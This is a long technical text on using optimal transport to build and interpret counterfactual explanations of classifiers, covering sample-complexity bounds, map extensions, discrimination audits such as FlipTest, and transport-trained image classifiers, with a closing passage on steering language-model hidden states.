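Let $P_n$ be a random sample of $n$ people from a population $P$. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved that if the population's tails are not too heavy,

$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1(P_n,P)\ \le\ C\cdot\begin{cases} n^{-1/2} & d=1,\\ n^{-1/2}\log(1+n) & d=2,\\ n^{-1/d} & d\ge 3.\end{cases}$$

They also show why the $n^{-1/d}$ rate cannot be improved in general. If the population is spread evenly over a cube, and the cube is divided into $n$ small cubes with sides proportional to $n^{-1/d}$, a sample of $n$ people leaves about 37% of the small cubes empty on average. In each empty cube, a fixed share of the population is at a distance of order $n^{-1/d}$ from the nearest sampled person, so any plan must move that share at least that far. At this rate, halving the error with 10 features takes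 1,024 times as many people.

Some populations are easier to learn. If everyone has one of two profiles, a sample can differ from the population only in the share of each profile, so the error in $W_1$ falls like $n^{-1/2}$ for any number of features. The error falls similarly for data with a few common combinations of categories, although the constant grows with the number of combinations.

These rates describe how well a sample represents its population, but an explanation needs the map between two populations. Hütter and Rigollet (2019), in *Minimax estimation of smooth optimal transport maps*, give a lower bound on the error of any estimate $\hat T$ of the optimal map $T_0$. If $T_0$ has smoothness $\alpha\ge 1$ (roughly, $\alpha$ bounded derivatives), then for the hardest pair of populations

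$$\mathbb{E}\int\lVert\hat T(x)-T_0(x)\rVert^2\,dP(x)\ \ge\ c\,n^{-\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha-2+d}}$$

when $d\ge 3$. For the proof, they start from the map that leaves everyone in place and add tiny displacements inside some of the cells of a fine grid. If the cells are small enough, the resulting populations are so alike that $n$ samples cannot reliably tell them apart, yet the maps still differ by the amount in the bound.

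At $\alpha=1$ the root-mean-square error can fall no faster than $n^{-1/d}$, the same rate as before. Greater smoothness allows a faster rate. With 10 features, the bound allows the error to halve with about 25 times as many people at $\alpha=3$, compared with 1,024 times as many at $\alpha=1$. Hütter and Rigollet nearly attain the bound with an estimator that uses a grid of functions and is practical only for a few features.

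An affine map needs only means and covariances. Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, studied the Gaussian formula for $A$ and $b$ with sample values in place of the true ones. Let $T$ be the map computed from the true means and covariances and $\hat T$ its estimate. If both samples have size $n$ and both covariances have effective rank $r$, then with high probability

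$$\int\lVert\hat T(x)-T(x)\rVert\,dP(x)\ \le\ C\,\frac{r}{\sqrt n}.$$

The effective rank of a covariance matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest eigenvalue. It is 10 for ten uncorrelated features with equal variances, and 1.09 when one feature has variance 1 and the other nine each have variance 0.01.

Flamary and colleagues call this rate dimension-free, which is true of the exponent but not of the whole bound. They assume that all eigenvalues lie between two fixed constants, so $r$ grows in proportion to $d$. Doubling the number of features then requires about four times as many people for the same guarantee, whereas under the $n^{-1/d}$ rate it requires squaring the sample size.

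The populations need not be Gaussian, but if no affine map with a symmetric positive definite matrix carries one to the other, a bias remains. By the triangle inequality,

$$\int\lVert\hat T-T_0\rVert\,dP\ \le\ C\,\frac{r}{\sqrt n}+\int\lVert T-T_0\rVert\,dP .$$

The last term, the bias, does not depend on $n$. Suppose it is 0.3 and the error of the sample plan is exactly $n^{-1/d}$. The sample plan's error then falls below the bias at about 37 people with three features, but at about 170,000 people with ten. Real problems have different constants, but the contrast between low and high dimensions remains.

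### Why slicing does not rescue the map

Hütter and Rigollet's lower bound covers every map computed from the two samples, including one computed from projections, so slicing does not avoid these limits. The sliced distance between two populations can be estimated at a rate that does not worsen with dimension, but that rate applies only to the distance, which is a single number, and not to a map.

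Slicing also does not produce a plan that matches people in one population to people in the other, because the matchings that Cao and colleagues compute along separate directions can disagree, as the rankings by income and by savings did in the earlier example. Averaging the squared gaps from these matchings still gives a valid measure of how far apart the populations are.

### A family that does not fit

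Suppose four refused applicants are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the accepted people are at 5, 6, 7 and 20, and the model approves anyone at 5 or above. Matching in order sends each applicant to an accepted person, so validity is 100%. The means are 1.5 and 9.5, and the standard deviations are 1.118 and 6.103, so the affine map fitted to these moments is

$$T(x)=9.5+5.459\,(x-1.5).$$

| Method | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Validity |
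|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching in order | 5 | 6 | 7 | 20 | 100% |
| Affine, from means and variances | 1.3 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 17.7 | 75% |
| Affine, least squares on the matching | 2.6 | 7.2 | 11.8 | 16.4 | 75% |
| The same, with approval required | 5 | 8.6 | 12.1 | 15.7 | 100% |

The moment map reproduces the accepted group's mean and variance exactly, but the bank would still refuse the first applicant after the move. The accepted person at 20 accounts for most of the variance, and because the map is affine, it can only reproduce that variance by spreading everyone out in both directions. If each of the four positions stands for a quarter of a large population, the average distance between the map's destinations and the right ones is 3, and collecting more data will not reduce it.

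If the outlier, the accepted person at 20, were at 8 instead, the sample plan would change only for the applicant at 3, but the affine map would become a shift by 5 and change for everyone.

A different fitting method helps only a little. *Constrained Approximate Optimal Transport Maps* (2024) shows that, for a fixed plan, the best map in a restricted family is the least-squares fit to the plan's average destinations. For affine maps, this fit lowers the mean squared error from 11.7 to 10.8, but the first applicant still reaches only 2.6. Requiring approval for all four applicants restores validity but raises the error to 12.9. Valero-Leal and colleagues avoid this conflict between the target and the model because they require approval and have no accepted population to reproduce.

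### Giving a new person an answer

Computing a new plan whenever someone applies requires more accepted places and can change advice that earlier applicants have already received. With an exact solver, the computing time also grows with the cube of the sample size. The alternative is to extend the existing plan to new inputs.

In the earlier example, people at 0 and 1 move to accepted places at 2 and 4. The table shows how four extensions handle these two people and a newcomer at 0.6.

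| Extension | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Prices, with 10 at the place at 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Smooth interpolation | 2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Entropic map, $\varepsilon=2$ | 2.54 | 3.10 | 3.46 |

The nearest-neighbour extension gives a newcomer the destination of the most similar person in the sample. In *Plugin Estimation of Smooth Optimal Transport Maps*, Manole, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) prove that, for maps with bounded slopes, its error shrinks at the best possible rate as the sample grows, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary regression usually needs more neighbours as the sample grows, but one is enough here because the error in the plan outweighs the noise that averaging would remove. The destination jumps halfway between two sampled people, so if the midpoint is 0.5, newcomers at 0.49 and 0.51 get different destinations. Manole and colleagues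 also propose fitting the gradient of a smooth convex function to the plan. The resulting map has the same guarantee and no jumps, but the analyst has to choose a limit on its slope.

If the plan splits the neighbour's mass, the nearest-neighbour formula averages the destinations. This average is the barycentric projection of the plan, which *Large-Scale Optimal Transport and Mapping Estimation* (2017) describes as turning a weighted one-to-many map into an ordinary one. The averaged destinations generally do not reproduce the target distribution. When people at 1 and 4 had to fill places at 5, 6 and 9, each person's mass had to be split between two places, and the average destinations are 5.33 and 8. These have a variance of 1.78, compared with 2.89 for the three places.

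The variables from the dual problem can be used to map new inputs without averaging. In *Statistical Estimation of Monge Transport Maps via Brenier Potentials*, Cazelles, Pauwels and Portales (2026) send each new input to the accepted point with the lowest sum of transport cost and dual variable. Except for ties, the destination is therefore an actual accepted input. Most solvers return the dual variables with the plan, so there is nothing to tune. With $d > 2$ features, Cazelles and colleagues guarantee an average error of order $n^{-1/(4d)}$. This rate is slow, but it covers maps with jumps, which occur when the accepted population forms separate clusters. If the target is a fixed, known set of points, the exponent no longer worsens with dimension.

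The weakness of this extension is that the prices may not be unique. In the two-person example, the price at 2 can be anything from 8 to 12. If it is 8, the newcomer at 0.6 goes to 2, and if it is 12, they go to 4. Cazelles and colleagues conjecture that most finite problems have only one set of prices, apart from a common constant. That cannot be true for equally long lists with equal weights, because when one matching is strictly best, a range of prices is possible, and there is still a range after small changes to the data. An analyst should check whether a newcomer's destination changes across that range.

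In *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications*, De Lara, González-Sanz and Loubes (2021) choose the dual variables that leave the most slack, which gives 10 here. They then smooth the jump so that destinations change continuously between sampled people. They prove that the smoothed map converges to the true map under conditions on the shape of the populations, but give no rate. Centring and rescaling the accepted points first, so that they lie within distance 1 of the origin, guarantees that the smoothed map agrees with the plan for sampled people. Without this step, the printed formula sends the person at 1 to 2 instead of 4.

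The entropic map reuses the column factors $v_j$ from Sinkhorn's algorithm:

$$T_\varepsilon(x)=\frac{\sum_j y_j\,v_j\,e^{-\lVert x-y_j\rVert^2/\varepsilon}}{\sum_j v_j\,e^{-\lVert x-y_j\rVert^2/\varepsilon}} .$$

Pooladian and Niles-Weed (2021), in *Entropic estimation of optimal transport maps*, gave the first finite-sample guarantee for the entropic map. The map is smooth, and evaluating it for one person takes a single pass over the accepted points. Their guaranteed rate is slower than the best possible, although the map did well in their experiments. They stress that it does not in general carry $P$ to $Q$. In the table, it moves both sampled people towards the middle, and a larger $\varepsilon$ would move them further.

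An average of valid destinations can be invalid. Suppose the model approves people at 2 and 4 but refuses anyone between 2.5 and 3.5, as a tree ensemble might. The entropic map then sends all three people to refused inputs, and smooth interpolation does the same to the newcomer. This cannot happen with a linear score, because the score of an average is the average of the scores. More generally, averaging preserves validity if the approved region is convex.

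The remedy is to draw one destination according to the weights, or to take the one with the largest weight. Both give a real accepted input and keep categories intact, but neither enforces the quotas. If ten newcomers resemble the person at 1, all ten may go to the single place at 4.

A neural network can also learn the map and apply it to new inputs. It can represent curved boundaries and images, for which Valero-Leal and colleagues expect affine maps to be inadequate. De Lara and colleagues point out that an earlier method based on a generative adversarial network (a pair of networks trained against each other) is not guaranteed to converge to the optimal map. A network may also miss the target distribution, produce inputs that are refused, or recommend different changes after retraining. The lower bound for estimating maps also applies to networks, so a network can beat that rate only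 if the true map has structure that the network captures.

### A decision procedure

1. **Start with the purpose.** To explain one decision, use an individual counterfactual. To allocate limited places among a closed list of people, compute the exact plan between the two lists and ignore the convergence rates. To publish a rule for future applicants, fit a map.

2. **Look at the features that may change.** If categories have to change, use a plan whose destinations are real records. If categories matter but cannot change, split the group by category and fit a separate map to the numerical features in each part.

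3. **Compare the sample size with the dimension.** With up to three numerical features and a few thousand people, an extended sample plan is a reasonable first choice. With ten or more, start with an affine map. The Gaussian formula needs at least $d+1$ refused people, because the sample covariance is otherwise singular. Flamary and colleagues' bound suggests having many more than $r^2$, so with ten equally variable features and 100 people, a diagonal or scaled map is safer than a full one.

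4. **Test for bias.** Fit the map on half of the people and again on all of them, and compare the two maps and their validity on a separate sample. If the maps differ a lot, the sample is too small for that many parameters. If they agree but many people are still refused, the family is wrong. Requiring approval, fitting a mixture or returning to a sample plan may then help, but more data will not.

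5. **Choose the extension according to the model.** For a linear model with numerical features, the entropic map or smooth interpolation gives valid advice without jumps. For a tree ensemble or a neural network, use the prices or an unaveraged nearest neighbour. In every case, run the model on the final destination before giving it to anyone, and fall back on an individual search if the model refuses it.

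## Reading a map or plan as an explanation

The methods so far return a list of moved inputs, a table of matches (the plan) or a matrix of coefficients. For 100 people with 20 features, the list holds 2,000 values and the plan holds 10,000 entries. Naumann, in *Towards XAI for Optimal Transport*, considers such a solution a black box, much like a deep neural network, because few people could work out from it what changed and why. An analyst has to summarise the solution to put it into words, and every summary omits some of the detail.

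### Quantiles, feature by feature

The simplest summary compares one feature at a time. The analyst sorts the factual and counterfactual values separately, then subtracts the factual value from the counterfactual one at each rank. When incomes of 1, 2 and 3 become 5, 7 and 9, the differences are 4, 5 and 6, so the top of the group rises most. Comparing means would give only the average increase, 5. Cao and colleagues plot both sets of quantiles for each numerical feature and use histograms for categorical ones.

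Plotting each feature's quantiles separately can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose two applicants have income and savings of (1, 1) and (3, 3), and their counterfactuals are (1, 3) and (3, 1). Neither feature's quantiles change, but the sums of income and savings go from 2 and 6 to 4 and 4. Cao and colleagues add a plot of the inputs projected onto random directions, which can reveal such a change.

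Cao and colleagues also report percentage changes within bands of ranks. For the HELOC neural network, Discount changed the features by 6% to 10% in the outer bands and by 265% between the 30th and 70th percentiles. GLOBE-CE and DiCE also peak in this middle band, at 516% and 326%, which suggests that the peak is an artefact of using percentages. Standardised features have middle values close to zero, where even a small change is a large percentage, so absolute differences in the original units are safer. Cao and colleagues instead argue that middle values should be easier to move than extreme ones.

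### The German Credit analysis

Cao and colleagues trained a neural network on all the features of the German Credit data, but allowed only age, credit amount and loan duration to change. They noticed that small adjustments could change the predicted risk a lot, particularly for borrowers aged 40 to 50 with loans of around 8,000. They also noticed that, among younger borrowers, the predicted risk fell as the credit amount rose.

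Many borrowers aged 20 to 30 had small loans and a high-risk label. Cao and colleagues' explanation is that these borrowers were high-risk because they were young, but the network wrongly learned to associate the risk with small loans.

The transport result supports only the observation about the network's predictions, and only in part. The moved inputs show that the network assigns lower risk to some young people with larger loans, but they do not isolate the effect of credit amount, because age and duration could change at the same time. To isolate that effect, an analyst would vary the credit amount and hold the other features fixed.

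Cao and colleagues proposed this explanation of the network's behavior but did not test it. The network had age as an input, so if risk depended on age alone, a well-fitted network would not need credit amount to distinguish between people of the same age. Lenders may instead have given large loans only to the most promising young applicants, in which case larger loans would really be associated with lower risk. Comparing the recorded risk labels of young borrowers with small loans to those of young borrowers with large loans would help to decide between the two explanations.

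Cao and colleagues also claim that only a distributional method can provide such insights, but a plot of predicted risk against credit amount for young borrowers could show the same pattern without any transport.

### The input and output plans side by side

A heat map can display each of Discount's two plans, one for inputs and one for outputs, with darker cells for larger shares. If the factual people and their counterfactuals are listed in the same order, a dark diagonal in the input heat map means that the plan pairs most people with their own counterfactuals.

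The input map is an average over many directions. With 100 people, even a small move can change someone's rank along one direction and so mismatch them. But the mismatches differ between directions, so each gets little weight in the average and the diagonal still stands out.

For a neural network on the cardiovascular data, Cao and colleagues found a clear diagonal in the input map and a weaker one in the output map. They conclude that small changes to the inputs reordered the patients' predicted risks, and recommend investigating any model that shows this pattern.

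That conclusion requires an output map that compares people's ranks before and after the change. The algorithm's output plan instead matches the new outputs to the target outputs, which may be listed in an arbitrary order. Suppose three people score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before the change and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 after it, so their ranking stays the same. If the target list is 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, the plan matches the first person to the second entry, the second person to the third and the third person to the first, which leaves the diagonal empty.

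The remedy is to put the target scores in the same order as the factual ones, so that the lowest target score is listed beside the person with the lowest factual score, and so on. An off-diagonal entry then indicates a change of rank, though the change may have no practical consequence, as when two patients with risks of 0.101 and 0.102 swap places.

### The coefficients of an affine map

An affine map is easier to read if we write it as a change:

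$$x'-x=(A-I)\,x+b .$$

Each row of $A-I$ shows how the change in one feature depends on all the starting values. With eight features, even a symmetric $A$ has 36 independent entries. Valero-Leal and colleagues summarise such maps with a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows show which variables help to predict which others.

Valero-Leal and colleagues give an example with data on California housing. The classifier labels a group of houses as cheap, and a symmetric affine map moves them into the expensive class. The network has 17 nodes, one for each original feature, one for each counterfactual feature and one for the distortion limit $K$. They choose the arrows with the PC algorithm, which tests which variables are independent given others, and then fit a linear equation to each node by maximum likelihood. They forbid arrows from counterfactual to original features, between counterfactual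 features, and from $K$ to original features.

In the fitted network, the counterfactual median income depends mainly on the original median income, while latitude and longitude affect each other's counterfactual values. In standardised units, the equation for latitude is

$$\text{Lat}'=-0.8-0.27\,\text{Lon}+0.83\,\text{Lat}+0.15\,K .$$

Valero-Leal and colleagues interpret the $-0.8$ as a push to the south, which almost disappears at $K=5$. This is correct for a house at average latitude and longitude, where the push is $-0.8+0.75=-0.05$. At $K=5$, a house one standard deviation north and east of the average moves south by 0.49, and a house one standard deviation south and west of it moves north by 0.39.

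The negative coefficient on longitude probably comes from the classifier. In the earlier formula for the unconstrained map, the entry for features $j$ and $k$ is $-w_jw_k/\lVert w\rVert^2$, which is negative when $w_j$ and $w_k$ have the same sign. The negative coefficient and the push to the south together suggest that the classifier rates houses as cheaper towards both the north and the east.

However, a single equation cannot describe the maps for every $K$. At $K=1.01$ the map can hardly stretch or compress anything, so the coefficient on latitude has to be about 1 and the one on longitude about 0. The fitted values of 0.83 and −0.27 mix maps with different values of $K$. A single map is better explained by its own $A$ and $b$, or by a network fitted to that map alone. The arrows into counterfactual features describe how the map computes its output, not how the housing market works, although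 Valero-Leal and colleagues suggest that the arrows may have some causal meaning.

### Simpler maps and what they leave out

Kulinski and Inouye (2022), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, simplify the map itself. Their aim is to explain how one observed dataset differs from another, and Cao and colleagues suggest applying the same tools to a factual and a counterfactual population. A $k$-sparse map changes at most $k$ features. A $k$-cluster map divides the population into $k$ clusters and gives each cluster its own shift. To show how much a simple map $T$ leaves out, Kulinski and Inouye compute

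$$\text{PercentExplained}=1-\frac{W_2^2(T_\#P,Q)}{W_2^2(P,Q)} ,$$

which is 0 if $T$ leaves everyone in place and 1 if it reproduces the target exactly.

For a sparse map, they choose the $k$ features whose means differ most. They then either shift each chosen feature by the difference in means or copy that feature's values from the optimal plan. In the earlier Gaussian example, the means rise by 3 and 1, each standard deviation changes by 1, and the squared distance is 12.

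| Map | Features changed | Squared distance left | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the first feature | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Shift and stretch the first feature | 1 | 2 | 83% |
| Shift both features | 2 | 2 | 83% |
| Full optimal map | 2 | 0 | 100% |

Choosing features by their means can miss a feature whose spread changes but whose mean does not. The paper's appendix derives a better rule for maps that copy from the optimal plan, which is to choose the features with the largest squared moves under that plan.

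Kulinski and Inouye tried sparse maps on the differences in word counts between online comments about women and comments about men. An ordinary comparison of means lists nearly 30,000 words. With three words (adding "man" and "men" and removing "woman"), simple shifts explained 2.6% of the difference and values from the optimal plan explained 10.8%. With ten words, the figures were still only 2.8% and 16.8%.

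A cluster map is built by pairing each source point with its destination under the optimal plan, clustering the pairs, and shifting each cluster by the difference between its source and destination centres. Clustering helps when people move in different directions. In the earlier example of a model that approves anyone at least 2 from zero, applicants at −1 and 1 move to −2 and 2. Two clusters explain all of this movement, whereas a common shift explains none of it because the mean stays at zero.

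On census data, Kulinski and Inouye mapped men to women using age, education and whether income exceeded $50,000. On average, the chance of a high income was 20% lower for women. With four clusters, the largest gap was among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the chance fell from nearly 100% for men to 38% for women. But income helped define the clusters, so this one consists almost entirely of high-earning men and the women matched to them. This drop therefore does not measure the income gap among all middle-aged graduates.

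Kulinski and Inouye treat a smaller $k$ as more readable but did not test this with users. They also acknowledge that the score measures how much of the change is missing without identifying which part. For counterfactuals, the missing part may be the one that matters. If incomes of 1, 2 and 3 have to become 5, 5 and 5, a common shift of 3 explains 93% of the change but leaves the lowest earner at 4, below the threshold.

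### Which features account for the cost

With squared distance, the transport cost is a sum over features:

$$W_2^2(P,Q)=\sum_j \int \bigl(x_j-T_j(x)\bigr)^2\,dP(x).$$

In the Gaussian example, the first feature contributes 10 to the total transport cost of 12, and the second contributes 2. These shares, like the plan itself, depend on the units and weights in the ground cost. The total can also be split by person. When incomes of 1, 2 and 3 become 5, 7 and 9, the highest earner accounts for 36/77 of the transport cost, or 47%.

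Plain Euclidean distance has no such simple split, because changing one feature by 3 and another by 4 gives a distance of 5, not 7. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025) introduces a method that attributes various kinds of Wasserstein distance to subgroups, features or interpretable subspaces. The paper reports high accuracy across diverse datasets and demonstrates the method in three use cases.

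An earlier experiment by Naumann shows why one might prefer this to explaining a classifier. The target data were the source data shifted only horizontally. A classifier trained to distinguish the two sets had a gradient with a vertical component, from which a reader would wrongly conclude that the vertical feature had changed too. Naumann also trained a network to approximate the Kantorovich potential, the price function $\varphi$ from the dual problem. Its gradient pointed almost exactly along the true shift, as expected, because for half the squared distance $\nabla\varphi(x)=x-T(x)$, the displacement with its sign reversed.

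The classifier's gradient is misleading only as a description of the data. If a bank used that classifier, the vertical feature would affect its decisions, and a counterfactual explanation should show this. A feature's share of the transport cost can also differ from its share of the change in the model's score. In the Gaussian example, where the score is $x_1+x_2$, the first feature accounts for 83% of the transport cost but only 75% of the rise in the average score.

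### Removing changes the model does not need

Counterfactuals often include changes that contribute little to the new output. *Refining Counterfactual Explanations With Joint-Distribution-Informed Shapley Towards Actionable Minimality* (You, Bian and Cao, 2026) uses a transport plan to remove them. In the paper's example, an online shop wants more customers to register. Two plans each lead two of four customers to register, but one changes four values in the customer table and the other changes only two.

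Finding the fewest changes is computationally hard even with one feature and a linear model. The proposed method, COLA (Counterfactuals with Limited Actions), therefore uses a heuristic:

1. Generate counterfactuals with any existing method.
2. Compute a transport plan between the factual and counterfactual rows.
3. Use the matched rows to estimate how much each changed value contributes to the new output.
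4. Select a limited number of values to change, and copy them from the matched rows.

The third step uses Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could switch from one row's values to the other's. Suppose a model scores applicants by income plus a tenth of their savings and approves scores of at least 5. An applicant with income 2 and savings 3 has a counterfactual with income 5 and savings 4. The income change adds 3 to the score and the savings change adds 0.1. Changing income alone raises the score to 5.3, so the applicant doesn't need to save more to be approved.

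COLA randomly selects which values to change, with probabilities proportional to their contributions. If it is allowed to change only one value here, it has a 3% chance of selecting savings, and the applicant would still be refused. Selecting the value with the largest contribution would avoid this.

You et al. also found that the transport plan can work better than the known pairing between each person and the counterfactual generated for them. Suppose, for example, that a model approves anyone with an income of 5. Applicant A earns 4 and rents, while applicant B earns 2 and owns a home. A search returns a homeowner earning 5 as A's counterfactual and a renter earning 5 as B's, so each applicant has to change both income and housing. The transport plan swaps the two counterfactuals, so each applicant has to change only income.

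You and colleagues support the choice of plan with a theorem. If the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then the $W_1$ distance between the factual outputs and the target outputs is at most

$$L\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\lVert x_i-r_j\rVert^2},$$

where $r_j$ are the counterfactual rows, and the optimal plan $p$ makes this bound as small as possible. But the distance on the left concerns the original inputs, so it stays the same whichever plan one uses. The theorem does not show that the refined counterfactuals achieve the desired output.

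You et al. report that, in experiments, COLA needed far fewer feature changes than the original counterfactuals to reach similar, and sometimes equal, outcomes, and that it was close to optimal in some settings. But COLA counts every change equally, so it may replace two small changes with one large one. It also mixes values from two rows, which can produce a combination that no real person has, such as a trainee's job with a director's salary.

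### Whose decision flips

Transport can also match two existing groups, which lets an analyst compare how a model treats similar members of each. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) uses this matching to look for discrimination. To examine a hiring model, it maps women onto men at the lowest total transport cost and runs the model on each woman and her male counterpart. The women whose counterparts receive a different decision form the flipset. It has a negative part, for rejected women with hired counterparts, and a positive part, for hired women with rejected counterparts.

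For each part, a transparency report then ranks the features twice, by the average difference between the women and their counterparts and by how consistently that difference has the same sign.

With an exact one-to-one map, the size of the positive part minus the size of the negative part equals the number of women hired minus the number of men hired. Equal hiring rates therefore make the two parts equal in size, but both may still be large. Black and colleagues tested a model designed to equalise hiring rates, using artificial data on work experience and hair length. It hired 30% of the women and 27% of the men. Of 10,000 women, 715 were in the negative part and 1,215 in the positive part. The women in the positive part had hair 1.6 standard deviations longer than their counterparts', and those in the negative part had 1.3 standard deviations less work experience. The model did give substantial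 weight to both features, so it favoured applicants with long hair.

These figures also show an error in the map. The two parts differ by 500 women, or 5% of the total, while the hiring rates differ by only about 3 percentage points. Black and colleagues approximated the optimal map with a generative adversarial network, and the men it generated did not quite match the real ones.

In another test, Black and colleagues deliberately made a model of Chicago arrest data depend on narcotics arrests, which correlate with race. Of the 3,683 Black people whom the model labelled high-risk, 1,290 had white counterparts labelled low-risk. Of the 37,877 labelled low-risk, only 4 had white counterparts labelled high-risk. Narcotics arrests ranked first in the transparency report. But when they mapped only people whose true label was high-risk, 102 Black people labelled low-risk had white counterparts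 labelled high-risk, and age was among the most consistent differences. The white people in that group were all quite young, so the map had to match some older Black people to younger white ones.

Black and colleagues treat a flipset as a starting point for investigation. A person in it has not necessarily been discriminated against, since a difference in relevant experience may justify the decision. A feature in the report may merely correlate with the one the model uses. Whether a person would have had their counterpart's features as a member of the other group is a separate, causal question.

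FlipTest uses an approximate map because the exact one was unstable. With 500 people per group, redrawing the rest of the sample changed one person's exact counterpart drastically, and the approximate counterpart much less. But a stable map can still be wrong, as a map that sent every woman to the average man would be. The network that approximates the optimal map need not converge to it, so the flipset may remain wrong however much data one collects. De Lara and colleagues show that flipsets and transparency reports based on their own extension of the exact plan become consistent as the sample grows.

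Mapping one sample onto another from the same population shows how many flips come from error alone. Black and colleagues did this with two samples of 10,000 points and a deliberately erratic classifier, and found 167 flips in one direction and 148 in the other. An auditor can run the same check by splitting one group at random and mapping one half onto the other.

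## Transport in images and in language models' internal representations

The methods described so far represent the difference between two inputs as a list of numbers and use the size of those numbers to measure how much has changed. This works reasonably well for incomes and debts, but not for pixels or words.

A row of ten pixels is all black (0) except for a white one (1) at position 3. Moving the white pixel to position 4 changes two values by 1, so the squared pixel distance is 2. Moving it to position 9 also gives 2, and deleting it gives only 1. With this ground cost, fading an object out counts as a smaller change than shifting it by one pixel. Halfway along the straight route from position 3 to position 4, the row contains two grey pixels instead of one white pixel. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) suggests that this ground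 cost is why minimising a Wasserstein-like distance between sets of images produces blurry results.

One remedy is to treat each image as a distribution of brightness and measure the distance between images by transport too. Moving the white pixel then has a squared cost of 1 for position 4 and 36 for position 9. In a case study on very noisy microscope images, Lager, Mordant and Moscovich (2025), in *Quantifying the noise sensitivity of the Wasserstein metric for images*, found that this distance could still capture the geometry of the data where Euclidean distance failed. But using it as the ground cost between two sets of 1,000 images requires solving a million small transport problems before the main one. Size is also a problem for transport maps. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so a symmetric affine map would have about 11 billion unknowns.

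A sentence cannot be shifted by a vector, because there is nothing halfway between two words. Replacing a single word often fails too. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) points out that changing the gender of one noun can leave a sentence ungrammatical. In Spanish, for example, making "la vecina simpática" (the friendly neighbour) masculine changes all three words. Other properties, such as the writing style of a clinical note, are hard to edit by hand, so *CausaLM* (2020) proposes changing the model's internal representation of the text instead.

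### A classifier trained with a transport loss

For images, one option is to build the transport into the classifier. The gradient of an ordinary network's score shows which pixels affect the score most, but following it usually adds faint noise that changes the predicted class without changing what a person sees. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, study networks whose gradients behave better. Such a network computes a score $f$ that can change by at most one unit per unit of distance between images:

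$$|f(x)-f(z)|\le\lVert x-z\rVert .$$

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the images of two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The sign of $f$ gives the predicted class, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_Q f-\mathbb{E}_P f+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\max\bigl(0,\ m-y f(x)\bigr).$$

The first two terms come from the dual transport problem. When the ground cost is distance, a single function can serve as both dual potentials, and the largest value of $\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f$ is $W_1(P,Q)$. These terms alone give a poor classifier, so the third term penalises every image whose score is not on the correct side of zero by at least the margin $m$.

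The direction of the gradient follows from the prices. If the optimal plan sends $x$ to $z$, the price difference must equal the cost of the move, so $f(x)-f(z)=\lVert x-z\rVert$. Since $f$ can fall by at most one per unit of distance, it must fall at exactly that rate all the way from $x$ to $z$. Where the gradient exists, it therefore has length 1 and points directly away from $z$:

$$z=x-\lVert x-z\rVert\,\nabla f(x).$$

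If the network classifies both images correctly, the score reaches zero on this line, at $x-f(x)\nabla f(x)$. No other point on the decision boundary is closer, because the score cannot fall faster than it does along this line. The smallest change that flips the class therefore moves the image towards its counterpart in the other class.

This argument gives the direction of the move but not its length, and it applies to the ideal $f$ rather than to a trained approximation. The margin term gives extra weight to images whose scores fall inside the margin, so the plan connects reweighted versions of the two classes. If the plan splits an image between destinations in different directions, $f$ has no gradient at that image. Serrurier and colleagues rule this out for classes with smooth densities, but their result doesn't cover a training set, which contains finitely many images.

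They also state that the ideal $f$ classifies everything correctly if $m$ is less than twice the smallest distance between the classes, but that condition is too weak. Suppose 90% of the data are at 1 with label $+1$, 10% are at 0 with label $-1$, and $m=1.5$. The loss is lowest when $f(1)=1.5$ and $f(0)=0.5$, which misclassifies the data at 0.

### What the images and the scores show

Serrurier and colleagues generate counterfactual images by computing $x-t\,f(x)\nabla f(x)$ with $t>1$, which moves each image past the decision boundary and so changes it more than is needed to switch its class. A handwritten 0 becomes a recognisable 5, and faces acquire blond hair or a closed mouth. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the changes suggest that the network identifies cats mainly by eye colour and nose size. The images are less clear for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They judge the images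 only by eye. The ground cost is still pixel distance, which suits a change of hair colour better than a change of position.

Fidelity and instability measure how good the gradient is as a heat map of important pixels. Fidelity is the correlation between the importance of a set of pixels and the fall in the score when noise replaces them. Instability is one minus the rank correlation between the heat maps of similar images. Each cell gives the value for the transport-trained network first, then the value for an ordinary network of similar size.

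| Dataset | Fidelity (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.156 / −0.001 | 0.59 / 0.91 |
| CelebA, moustache label | 0.244 / 0.052 | 0.51 / 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 / 0.080 | 0.58 / 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 / 0.004 | 0.60 / 0.74 |

The gain in fidelity was largest on ImageNet, where the counterfactual images were least convincing, so a good heat map does not guarantee a good counterfactual. The heat maps also matched the image regions that people consider important more closely than the heat maps of over 100 other networks, including one trained specifically to match those regions.

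The method lowers accuracy from 98% to 96% on cats and dogs and from 75% to 67% on ImageNet. Doubling the size of the ImageNet network raised its accuracy to 70%. Training takes three to six times as long, and the method cannot explain a classifier already trained in the usual way.

### Moving the hidden states of a language model

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, which every layer updates. These lists are the model's hidden states, and unlike words, they can be shifted and stretched. A researcher collects the states for two sets of texts, such as toxic and non-toxic comments, and treats them as the source $P$ and the target $Q$. Activation steering moves the states of new text from $P$ towards $Q$ while the model runs, which often changes what it writes.

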